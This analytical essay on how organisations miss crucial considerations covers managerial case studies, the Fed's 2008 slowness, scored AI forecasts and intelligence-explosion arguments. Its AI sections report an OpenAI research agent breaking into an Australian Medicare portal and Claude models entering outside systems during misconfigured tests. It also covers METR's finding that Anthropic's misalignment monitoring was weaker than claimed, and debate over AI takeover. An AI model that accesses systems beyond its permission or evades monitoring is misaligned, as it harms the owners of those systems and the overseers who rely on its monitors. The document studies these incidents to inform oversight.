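His data on how many options managers developed are more useful. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than 20 percent of the decisions. Those decisions succeeded 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the rest. There were about 70 of them, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but managers who develop several options may also be more careful in other ways.

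Having only one option changes which facts can overturn a plan. Suppose plan A looks worth 100 and plan B would be worth 80. If the organisation has developed both, an objection that takes 30 off the value of A is a crucial consideration, because it should make the organisation switch to B. If nobody has developed B, the choice is between 70 and nothing, so A goes ahead and the same objection leads only to a minor adjustment.

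In one of Nutt's cases, a maker of air conditioners accepted a licence for a solar heat pump during an energy crisis, in return for developing one of its parts. The firm spent eight years looking for a suitable material and never found one. Nobody had checked whether the product would raise sales. The project ended only when energy became cheaper. People inside the firm had known for years that the idea didn't work, but subordinates were reluctant to tell the chief executive, so this was mainly a failure to pass on bad news.

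The Ohio Department of Claims had a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits. Staff grouped similar claims to process them faster but did not investigate why so many were arriving. When claims were taking a year to process, the director discovered by chance a loophole in the law that had accidentally loosened the eligibility rules, and the legislature closed it. An earlier inquiry into the cause could have found the loophole, so it was knowable by the test used for the dam.

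Nutt also found that managers favoured quick action even when nothing was urgent, and that hurrying often made them take longer. Those who imposed a ready-made idea had to defend and repeatedly modify it. Managers who searched several times, learning from each round, had fewer changes to make later. If he is right, the cost of searching, c in the earlier formula, was sometimes negative. All the decisions with repeated searches succeeded, but there were only nine.

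### The Federal Reserve before the crash

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates, and the Federal Reserve publishes a full transcript of each meeting about five years later. Fligstein, Stuart Brundage and Schultz (2017), in *Seeing Like the Fed*, used these transcripts to study why the committee was so slow to recognise the financial collapse of 2008. They found that members generally interpreted worrying facts in a positive light, and treated information that did not fit this view as marginal or normal.

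Their explanation is that members shared a framework, macroeconomic theory. Members knew about foreclosures and about the securities that banks had made out of mortgages, but the theory gave them no ready way to link the two to each other and to a threat to the whole economy.

Suppose housebuilding makes up 6 percent of national output and falls by a quarter. The direct loss is 1.5 percent of output, which lower interest rates might offset. An economist who asks who owns the mortgages also sees that some banks may fail and others may stop lending. One who looks only at output would miss this, even with the same figures. Talking would help a group with a hidden profile, in which the relevant facts are split among members, but here the members could have shared every fact and still missed the connection between housebuilding and the banks.

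Equitable Growth's *Reading the Federal Reserve's 2008 Meeting Transcripts* complicates this picture by identifying five people in the 2008 meetings who broadly understood the situation. They include Janet Yellen, of the San Francisco Fed, and William Dudley, whose presentations on the markets directed the committee's attention to where it was needed. If so, some people had made the connection and said so in the room, and the committee's failure by then was giving their views too little weight. Fligstein and colleagues could still be right about most of the members. The difference affects the remedy, because appointing somebody with a different framework achieves little if the majority hears that person out and votes as before.

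The transcripts also cover only part of what the government could have done. On 16 September 2008, the day after the investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the committee left its main interest rate at 2 percent. By mid-December it had cut the rate almost to zero. If it had seen the danger in September, it might have made that cut three months earlier. Stricter supervision of mortgage lending several years before would probably have mattered more, but supervision was not the committee's job.

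As with the European Environment Agency's cases, a researcher judging whether the committee was unusually complacent would also need to see how it handled similar warnings in years when no crisis followed.

### Who underestimated AI

Forecasts have a date and a number, so nobody can revise them afterwards. The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). The groups that underestimated progress the most were the public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

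| What people were predicting | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
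| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on national output and employment | Most forecasters: not yet | Not yet |

Todd was more optimistic about AI than most forecasters, but gave only a 7 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem by December 2027. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, predicted that the largest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's actual revenue was about $65 billion a year. Overall, though, events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in that scenario.

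An error about a date is crucial only if it is larger than the spare time in somebody's plan. Suppose an education ministry needs three years to replace exams that students could pass by giving the questions to an AI. It starts in January 2026 because forecasters expect AI to be able to pass the exams in January 2030, which leaves a year to spare. The ministry still finishes in time if AI can pass them six months earlier than forecast. But if AI can pass them three years early, in January 2027, the ministry is only a third of the way through and needs a different plan, such as supervised exams that summer.

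Todd's FrontierMath forecast was out by more than three years, so it would have misled this ministry badly. The superforecasters' revenue forecast was out by at least five months, which would rarely matter to a government but could matter to a firm deciding how many chips to order. The surveyed researchers' mathematics forecast was out by 28 years. A foundation that relied on it in 2025 might have offered a team ten years' salary to solve one of the Millennium problems without AI, and would probably have spent the money differently had it known the forecast was wrong. The forecasters have so far been right about what matters most to an employment minister.

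Todd gives two reasons for his own early mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue, so he often chose a figure halfway between the fast and slow trends. That was a reasonable response to uncertainty, and it might equally have made him too optimistic. He also failed to appreciate that test scores tend to follow a curve on which a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20. People made a similar mistake about exponential growth in Wagenaar and Sagaria's experiment. Anyone could have avoided Todd's second mistake at the time, so it counts as neglect by those who based plans on such forecasts.

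The record is less conclusive than the number of misses suggests. If five forecasts were independent and each was as likely to be too fast as too slow, all five would be too slow by chance one time in 32. But most of these forecasts depend on a single trend in AI capabilities, so they are closer to one or two independent forecasts than to five. Todd also chose which forecasts to score, and he included his own.

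The company leaders made the most accurate forecasts despite their obvious motive to exaggerate, so an official who ignored them entirely because of that motive would have been worse informed. Todd estimates that when a leader promised something in six months, assuming it would take between six and 18 months would have worked pretty well.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute, then broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

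| Period | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Apparently nobody |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI's security team |
| 10 September to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI, then cybersecurity staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |

Only after these 92 days did the news reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

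More than half the delay passed before OpenAI discovered the breach. OpenAI documented it only after reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. An incident in July involving the AI company Hugging Face prompted that review, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian and others. Without that incident, the review might have begun later.

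The other 38 days were a failure of communication, and the form of OpenAI's message contributed to it. OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. That is a normal place to report a software flaw, but this was the first incident of its kind in Australia. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the email on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began to validate the flaw on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday, when they also told the country's signals intelligence agency. Bot Mutiny reports that staff first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September, twelve days after the email. Earlier that month, the acting prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Marles said that Altman did not mention the breach, which doesn't establish whether Altman knew of it.

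Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* that Anthony Albanese was angry about the delay. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Like the British vaccine officials in 2021, OpenAI could have investigated and acted at the same time. A two-line message in August would have let Services Australia check the portal while OpenAI kept reading its logs.

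The harm was small, as far as anyone knows. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, deleted data or kept a way back in. But attackers needed no password to exploit the flaw, so others could have used the same route all summer. The information was crucial to the decision to keep running the portal as it was. Once Services Australia had it, its staff started to repair and strengthen the system within days.

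The documents cover the government's side much better than the company's. They record the minute an Australian official opened an email, but most of what is known about the 29 days inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI's own account. This imbalance could easily lead a reader to think that the government was slower.

### What outside reviewers of Anthropic found

In July of the same year, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The test environment was supposed to have no internet access, but it was misconfigured. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed some others. In August, while gathering material for METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, staff came across the missed transcripts and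 found a fourth incident, from January. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely, and found nothing else as serious.

METR's request achieved more here than Anthropic's first search because somebody at Anthropic had to assemble a complete set of files for it. METR itself had not yet found anything.

METR also reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company judged that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low. One section covers misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The reviewers could read some material that the public version leaves out. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough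 to do such harm. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and training. The unpublished examples led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These examples changed the reviewers' view of the monitoring but did not reverse their conclusion about the risk. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a model is both able and inclined to cause a catastrophe, and that monitoring would miss the attempt one time in ten. The risk is 0.5 percent. If the examples show that monitoring would miss it four times in ten, the risk rises to 2 percent. A company that has decided to stop at 10 percent would carry on in either case. But if better models raised the 5 percent chance to 50 percent, the same examples would move the risk from 5 percent to 20 percent, and the company would stop the project. A company can therefore reasonably leave a fact out of this year's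 public report, yet the same fact may be the most important one in next year's if its models have become more likely to attempt a catastrophe.

A company may have good reasons to keep such examples private, since they could help someone evade the monitoring. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing more. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could check. Outside researchers therefore need the evidence itself to work out what the standards should be. If only three reviewers see the examples, any mistake they share will go uncorrected.

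Jurkovic and colleagues' review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's risk report, so they could not look for anything the company had overlooked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic acted well in this case, but when companies have a veto, the public sees only the reviews they allow.

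METR had much more access for its next review, on the automation of AI research. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and a lot of other unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold in July.

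A threshold lets people agree beforehand what a fact will mean, so they have less to argue about when it arrives. This works only if someone can tell when the models cross the threshold. According to one commentator's reading in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), Anthropic's best tests of this kind had saturated, meaning the models scored too near the top for the tests to tell them apart. The commentator also reports that Anthropic had found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. The company then revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risks for the worse. Its managers had been relying on these filters, and no threshold would have alerted them to the gap.

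### Rehearsing an AI crisis

Role-playing exercises are another way to see what people might overlook in a real crisis. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes a conference in Berkeley where Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, ran one of these exercises. Many attendees already expected AI to reach human level soon and had presumably thought about such a crisis before, so they are a poor guide to what a minister who hasn't would overlook.

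Even with real ministers, an exercise would be weak evidence of how a government would behave. It can test only whether players notice the considerations that its designer put into the scenario. As in the laboratory experiments, nobody's career is at stake and there is no time to commission a study. Players also know that something is about to go wrong, whereas officials doing routine work do not know which email in a public inbox matters.

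An exercise can still expose a specific gap. Suppose twenty teams of officials play the same scenario, and fifteen never ask who has the authority to shut down a data centre. It would be worth finding out who has that authority and writing the name down, even though the result doesn't show that three-quarters of governments would forget to ask in a real emergency.

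## Why an intelligence explosion might make neglect more likely and more costly

News of the Medicare breach took 38 days to get from OpenAI's security team to the Australian prime minister's office. If technology developed ten times as fast, it would change about as much in 38 days as it now does in a year, but staff might still check the inbox once a day.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while human decision-making speeds up much less. They expect this mismatch to affect many of the most important decisions of the period.

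### How a century might fit into a decade

The argument starts with how fast human and AI research capacity are growing. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 percent a year. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the computing power available to run AI models was growing 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of any given ability was falling about tenfold a year. Together these trends would let developers run about 25 times as many copies each year, an increase of 2,400 percent, which is about 600 times the growth rate for human researchers.

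This growth hardly matters while AI does little research. But at that rate, an AI workforce that did 1 percent as much research as all human researchers would match them in about 17 months, and a year later it would do roughly 25 times as much as they do.

Technology does not advance in proportion to research, because researchers duplicate each other's work and make the easy discoveries first. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for both effects with a standard economic model:

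growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The model uses values of 0.75 for λ and 2.4 for β, based on earlier estimates for the whole economy. To make technology advance ten times as fast, research effort must first jump to 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5 times its present level. To keep up that pace as discoveries get harder, research effort must then grow by 40 percent a year, ten times the usual rate. After ten years, it would be 21.5 × 1.4^10, or about 620 times today's level.

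In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year in the decade after it matches human effort, a ten-millionfold increase. In the model, this produces more than three hundred years of progress.

Ten million is so much more than 620 that the argument can hold even if the numbers are badly wrong, but it is less secure if the equation relating research effort to progress is different. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse credit the economist Phil Trammell with pointing out that extra researchers may eventually have almost nothing useful to do except wait for experiments. If progress grows only with the logarithm of research effort, ten million times the effort makes progress about thirteen times as fast, even before allowing for discoveries getting harder. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is then no longer clear.

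Progress would also be uneven. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up least. This would make it harder to find missing considerations in time, because studies of long-term harm to health are among the slowest experiments.

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. People walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission about 200 days before the first atomic test, and the Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

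If everything sped up equally, including people, the same events would simply happen sooner. So in a second version of the thought experiment, technology advances as it really did, but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. This version is closer to the argument because it slows down only the people.

Institutions have fixed timetables too. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' public notice of its advisory meetings, and its key meeting on the Pfizer COVID-19 vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. If technology advanced ten times as fast, a month's wait would allow as much change as ten months do now.

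### Evidence that AI research is speeding up

Chan and colleagues ask the narrower question of whether AI could keep speeding up AI research through better software alone. The answer depends on r, which compares the speedup from extra research labour with the growing difficulty of each new advance. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

The central estimates cited for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. Better software now doubles the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. At the average of these estimates, each doubling after full automation would take 76 percent as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be ten times as fast as it is today, so a year's worth at today's pace would take five weeks.

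The uncertainty is large. In two of the three areas, the 90 percent range extends below 1, in one case to 0.38. The calculation also ignores limits on computing power and data. Training a leading model can take three months or more, much longer than the five weeks in which a year's progress is supposed to happen. Chan and colleagues mention possible ways around this, such as improving the same model repeatedly, but say it is unclear how much these can help.

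Measurements so far cover only the start of such a process. The most detailed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which took a small team 11 weeks. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when they included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

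Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at roughly twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Anthropic had said in a filing that same week that it might cross it very soon. A range of 1.1 to 2.9 is compatible with either view.

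Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that METR saw no clear bottleneck ahead in its assessment, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, less than a year away. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". A twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still begin to matter later.

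Another sign is the recent change in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on OpenAI's own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An official who had assumed the earlier rate would continue would have expected a year of progress at the new rate to take seven years.

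The new line may be steep because OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum user called gw recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that one of its founders described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. If this explanation is right, the line should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. gw does not claim to be certain, but this is a good reason not to extend the line very far.

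Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and not pass each limit until they can monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. A limit on loss alone could therefore miss gains in capability, a weakness it would share with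 a minister's scoring formula.

Other measures are mixed. Epoch AI, a research group, tracked four and found no acceleration in one of them, a set of coding problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. AI research has probably sped up, but nobody has shown that the speed-up will cause further speed-ups.

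### More to consider and less time to consider it

Faster progress would make neglect more likely partly because it would produce more considerations. In the earlier example, researchers found eight major considerations in forty years, and the chance of at least one reversal in the next decade was 40 percent. If ideas arrived ten times as fast, the chance would be 40 percent in a single year and above 99 percent over the decade. A ministry that reviewed its strategy every five years could expect two or three reversals between reviews.

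This argument assumes that ideas about what to do multiply as fast as inventions, which may be wrong. AI could produce thousands of new materials without anyone learning anything that would overturn a national strategy.

The planner would also have less time to search. In the original search example, there was a 20 percent chance that a reversing factor existed, a 50 percent chance of finding it, and a loss of 300 to avoid, so the search was worth 30 before costs. Now let that search take ten years, with the same chance of success in each year. The chance of missing the factor in any one year is 0.5^(1/10), or 0.933. A planner who has only one year will find it with a probability of 0.067, and the search is worth

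0.2 × 0.067 × 300 ≈ 4

A shorter search should cost less. If the cost falls from 10 to 1, the search is still worth doing, but the planner will go ahead with a fatal flaw 19 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. If the cost stays above 4, it is better not to search. Skipping a search that costs more than it is worth is sensible, so nobody in this example is careless. A factor that takes ten years to find may not even have been knowable by the test used for the dam, but the dam would still collapse.

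Discovering a crucial consideration doesn't help if nobody has time to read about it. Suppose a regulator can assess 20 submissions a year and currently receives 15. If submissions rise tenfold to 150 and one in thirty is crucial, five are crucial. Staff who pick 20 at random will read fewer than one of those five on average. They would do much better if they could recognise the crucial ones beforehand, but a crucial submission about the type of rock under a dam looks like any other technical document.

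Science already shows signs of this strain. Scientists use the server arXiv to post papers without waiting for a journal to review them. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. The announcement, *Updated Practice for Review Articles and Position Papers in arXiv CS Category* (2025), explained that AI had made such papers quick and easy to write. Hundreds of review articles arrived each month, and most did little more than list and describe other papers.

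Because a rule of this kind sorts papers by type, it delays a position paper with an important new argument but not a thin paper that reports a minor result. Moderators only screen papers, though, and the people who need a paper may still find it among many others. The rule is much stronger evidence that screeners are overloaded than that anyone has missed something crucial.

### Why the mistakes would cost more

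Neglect could also do more harm without becoming more common, if planners can no longer undo their mistakes. The table gives the expected loss from factors that the search misses, which is q × (1 − s) × L. As before, L is 100 if the planner can undo the plan and 300 if not.

| | Ten years to search | One year to search |
|---|---|---|
| The planner can undo the plan | 10 | 19 |
| The planner cannot undo the plan | 30 | 56 |

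Neglect becomes more likely as you move right and causes greater losses as you move down. An intelligence explosion might increase both the likelihood of neglect and the losses it causes, which in this example multiplies the expected loss by more than five.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect more irreversible decisions. A country with a short-lived technical lead could use it to claim resources in space and keep them permanently. A dictator could replace soldiers, who sometimes change sides, with AI systems that never do. Two governments might sign a treaty that machines enforce and be unable to leave it even if both regretted it. These are possibilities, not forecasts, and some depend on technology that does not exist.

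Early decisions can also last because later ones build on them. The main treaty on outer space has stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons with today's drones in mind, and those rules may still apply when a country can build millions of such weapons.

The philosopher David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

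Speed makes the dilemma worse when people come to depend on a technology faster but don't learn about its harms faster. If dependence and learning both sped up tenfold, people would know just as much at each stage of the technology's spread. Bangladesh sank its tube wells over about 25 years, and arsenic takes about ten years to cause skin lesions, so doctors began to see patients while many wells had yet to be sunk. If the country had sunk the same wells in two and a half years, it would have finished long before the first patient fell ill. No amount of computing power would have made the lesions appear sooner, though testing the water would have made it unnecessary to wait for them.

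Governments usually learn by making mistakes and correcting them. If technology advances ten times faster and a government still takes five years to notice and repeal a bad rule, people will have built fifty years' worth of technology around it.

Waiting for proof that an intelligence explosion is coming has the same drawback. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare it to buying home insurance after seeing smoke under the kitchen door. They suggest agreeing now on a trigger point, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. The argument over Anthropic's threshold shows how hard it may be to agree that a trigger point has been reached.

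### Unknown unknowns

MacAskill and Moorhouse list many challenges that an intelligence explosion could bring, from swarms of tiny armed drones to the rights of digital minds. They say the list is incomplete, and that technologies nobody has imagined, which they call unknown unknowns, might make up most of what is missing. They expect new concepts to be even harder to predict than new devices. People still understand little about consciousness or how to value very large populations, and a breakthrough on either could overturn the advice on everything else in the list.

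They again use the century after 1925 as evidence, arguing that many of its main challenges and ideas were nowhere near foreseeable, even for someone trying hard to predict them. This is probably true of most of them, although H. G. Wells had put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. A war minister who read it in 1925 would still have had no good reason to prepare for its weapons rather than those in other novels.

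A longer search does little for this kind of factor, because s is close to zero however many years the planner has. Being able to respond once the factor appears helps more. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore favour measures that improve decisions in general, and they want decision-makers to be ready to change their minds about fundamental matters. They also include neglect in their own list. They write that the biggest danger from radical new truths may be that society does not take them seriously enough, because of inertia, vested interests or a stubborn distrust of anything an AI argues. This would be a failure of weighing, and it would waste any improvement in discovery.

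### Decisions that cannot wait for superintelligence

Perhaps humanity should leave most of these problems to superintelligence. If it is hostile, preparing for anything else will have been pointless, and if it is friendly, it can solve the other problems better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this argument for some tasks. They see little point in a long manual search for new drugs if AI will soon do the same work far faster, and they would leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later.

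Their main objection is that superintelligence would arrive too late to help with some dangers. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and the superintelligence that came later would then be under that group's control. Other dangers come later, but the chance to prevent them comes early, because treaties take years to negotiate and politicians serve fixed terms.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win, because a country that has already won has no reason to sign. For example, the United States and China might both accept a deal in which whichever of them develops superintelligence first shares the benefits. Most people would be better off with a guaranteed 20 percent of an enormous fortune than with a 20 percent chance of all of it, since the second 20 percent would improve their lives much less than the first.

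In the search formula, an adviser that raised s to 0.9 would make a search worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 300, or 54. That could justify waiting several years for the adviser, but an adviser that arrives in two years can't help with a decision that has to be made next year. Keeping the decision open for longer would help, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest one way to do so, a temporary international ban on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System.

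### If the search speeds up too

The calculation with one year of search assumed that people would keep searching at the old rate. If AI made the search ten times as fast, one year would cover as much as ten years did before, and the value would return to 30. If AI made it a hundred times as fast, the search would find almost every factor it was able to find. This is a serious objection, because the same systems that invent new technologies can also look for flaws in them.

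How much AI helps depends on what the search involves. Chan and colleagues expect attack and defence in computer security to keep pace with each other, since AI can do most of the work on both sides. They are less hopeful about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture and inject each dose of vaccine.

If AI makes searching by reasoning about existing data ten times as fast, a one-year search will find half of the reversing factors that can be found that way. It will find 6.7 percent of those that come to light only through slow observation. If each kind makes up half of all reversing factors, the average chance of finding one is about 0.28 and the search is worth 17, much better than 4 but still well short of 30.

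Discovery is also only one of the four points of failure. Suppose AI raises the chance of discovery from 0.5 to 0.9, but haste halves the chance that officials hear of the factor, accept it and act in time, from 0.8 to 0.4. The overall chance of avoiding the mistake then falls from 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. With slightly different numbers it would have risen, so the effect on discovery alone isn't enough to determine whether neglect becomes more likely.

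### Slow adoption and the price of delay

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that society will change this fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI affects the world when people adopt it rather than when a laboratory invents it. Organisations have to redesign their work around a new technology, and they adopt it cautiously in dangerous settings, so Narayanan and Kapoor expected the large economic and social effects to take decades. If they are right, hospitals and schools will have time to learn from their mistakes.

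The objection is weaker where one organisation can act without waiting for anyone else. An army could move quickly if it feared that a rival would. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80 percent of Anthropic's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. But they also accept that even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

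Slow adoption of AI could even make neglect worse if it is uneven, for example if a company uses AI to build things faster but its regulator does not use AI to check them. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas could not easily use the best models available to the public.

Slowing everything down would also have drawbacks, as the case for an early launch of superintelligence showed. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not claim that fast progress is worse than slow progress, and the search example shows why. A plan with a ten-year search is worth 40. A plan with a one-year search that costs 1 is worth only about 23, but a country could carry out ten of these in the same decade, worth about 230 in total. On these figures, the country gains from going faster even though it makes more mistakes.

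That total assumes the country can survive each mistake. The chance that at least one of the ten plans has a fatal flaw nobody found is about 87 percent, compared with 10 percent for the single plan. If the plans are for ordinary dams, the gains from the other nine can make up for the one that collapses. If a single failure means nuclear war or a permanent dictatorship, there are no later plans to make up for it. The case for haste is therefore strong only for decisions that people can survive getting wrong.

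Methods of slowing down carry their own risks. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed powers could let a government hold back every AI company except its favourite. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest, among other options, starting the intelligence explosion earlier. That would spread it over a longer time and leave less room for software to improve later, so the fastest period would be less extreme. This might give people more time at the peak, but it would leave them less time to prepare beforehand, and nobody knows where the point of no return is.

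### Whether superintelligence can be aligned

In an online comment, one reader accused MacAskill and Moorhouse of leaving out a crucial consideration themselves. The reader argued that nobody has shown that superintelligence can be aligned with its makers' aims, even in principle, and that if it can't, AI will take over and questions about space law or digital rights will never come up. The reader put the chance of a takeover at about 90 percent and called for a global ban on building superintelligence until someone can do it safely.

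Moorhouse replied that a danger can undermine everything else without deserving all the effort. He compared someone who thinks a takeover is 60 percent likely with someone who thinks it is 1 percent likely. Other things being equal, the first person should consider work against a takeover 60 times as important as the second does. But the first person still sees a 40 percent chance that humans stay in control, compared with the second's 99 percent, so other preparation is about 0.4 times as important to the first person as to the second.

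Using the reader's own 90 percent lowers that last figure to about 0.1 and makes the advice to prepare for many challenges at once much harder to defend. The reader thought even this was too generous, since a ban would make most of the other preparation unnecessary.

The omission is less complete than the reader suggested. MacAskill and Moorhouse put AI takeover first in their list, say it has no agreed solution, and explain that they discuss it only briefly because others have covered it at length. They also discuss ways to slow the explosion down, though not a ban. They clearly knew of the consideration and told their readers about it, so the dispute is about how much weight to give it. The reader is right that their advice on this depends on a probability they never state.

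## Whether AI advice would find missing considerations and be heeded

Using AI to search for flaws in a plan helps only if the AI can find them and decision-makers act on what it finds. Researchers have tested how well AI forecasts events and persuades people, but hardly any seem to have tested whether it notices what a plan leaves out.

### Goals that nobody mentioned

In Bond and colleagues' experiments, students recognised the objectives they had missed as soon as they saw them on a master list. A language model could write such a list for any decision in seconds. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with a model's list, or given models a mixture of sound and flawed plans to see whether they can identify the flawed ones.

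The nearest work is about guessing what a user wants. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests four leading models on identifying a user's true goal when the request misstates it, often because the user is wrong about what the system can do. Suppose a minister wants fewer floods but asks for the cheapest dam of a certain size because she thinks the software only designs dams. A good adviser would ask about her goal. But it is easier to recover a goal she already has in mind than to raise one she has forgotten.

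An older test came closer to measuring the second skill. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) put seven prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. All three gave correct textbook answers when asked directly about values such as dignity, but they nearly always failed to notice when a scenario threatened such a value without naming it. Those models are long out of date and seven prompts are very few, but the method is good. A tester could give a current model the whole file on a dam, with the soluble rock mentioned in an appendix, ask how wide the spillway should be, and see whether the model mentions the rock.

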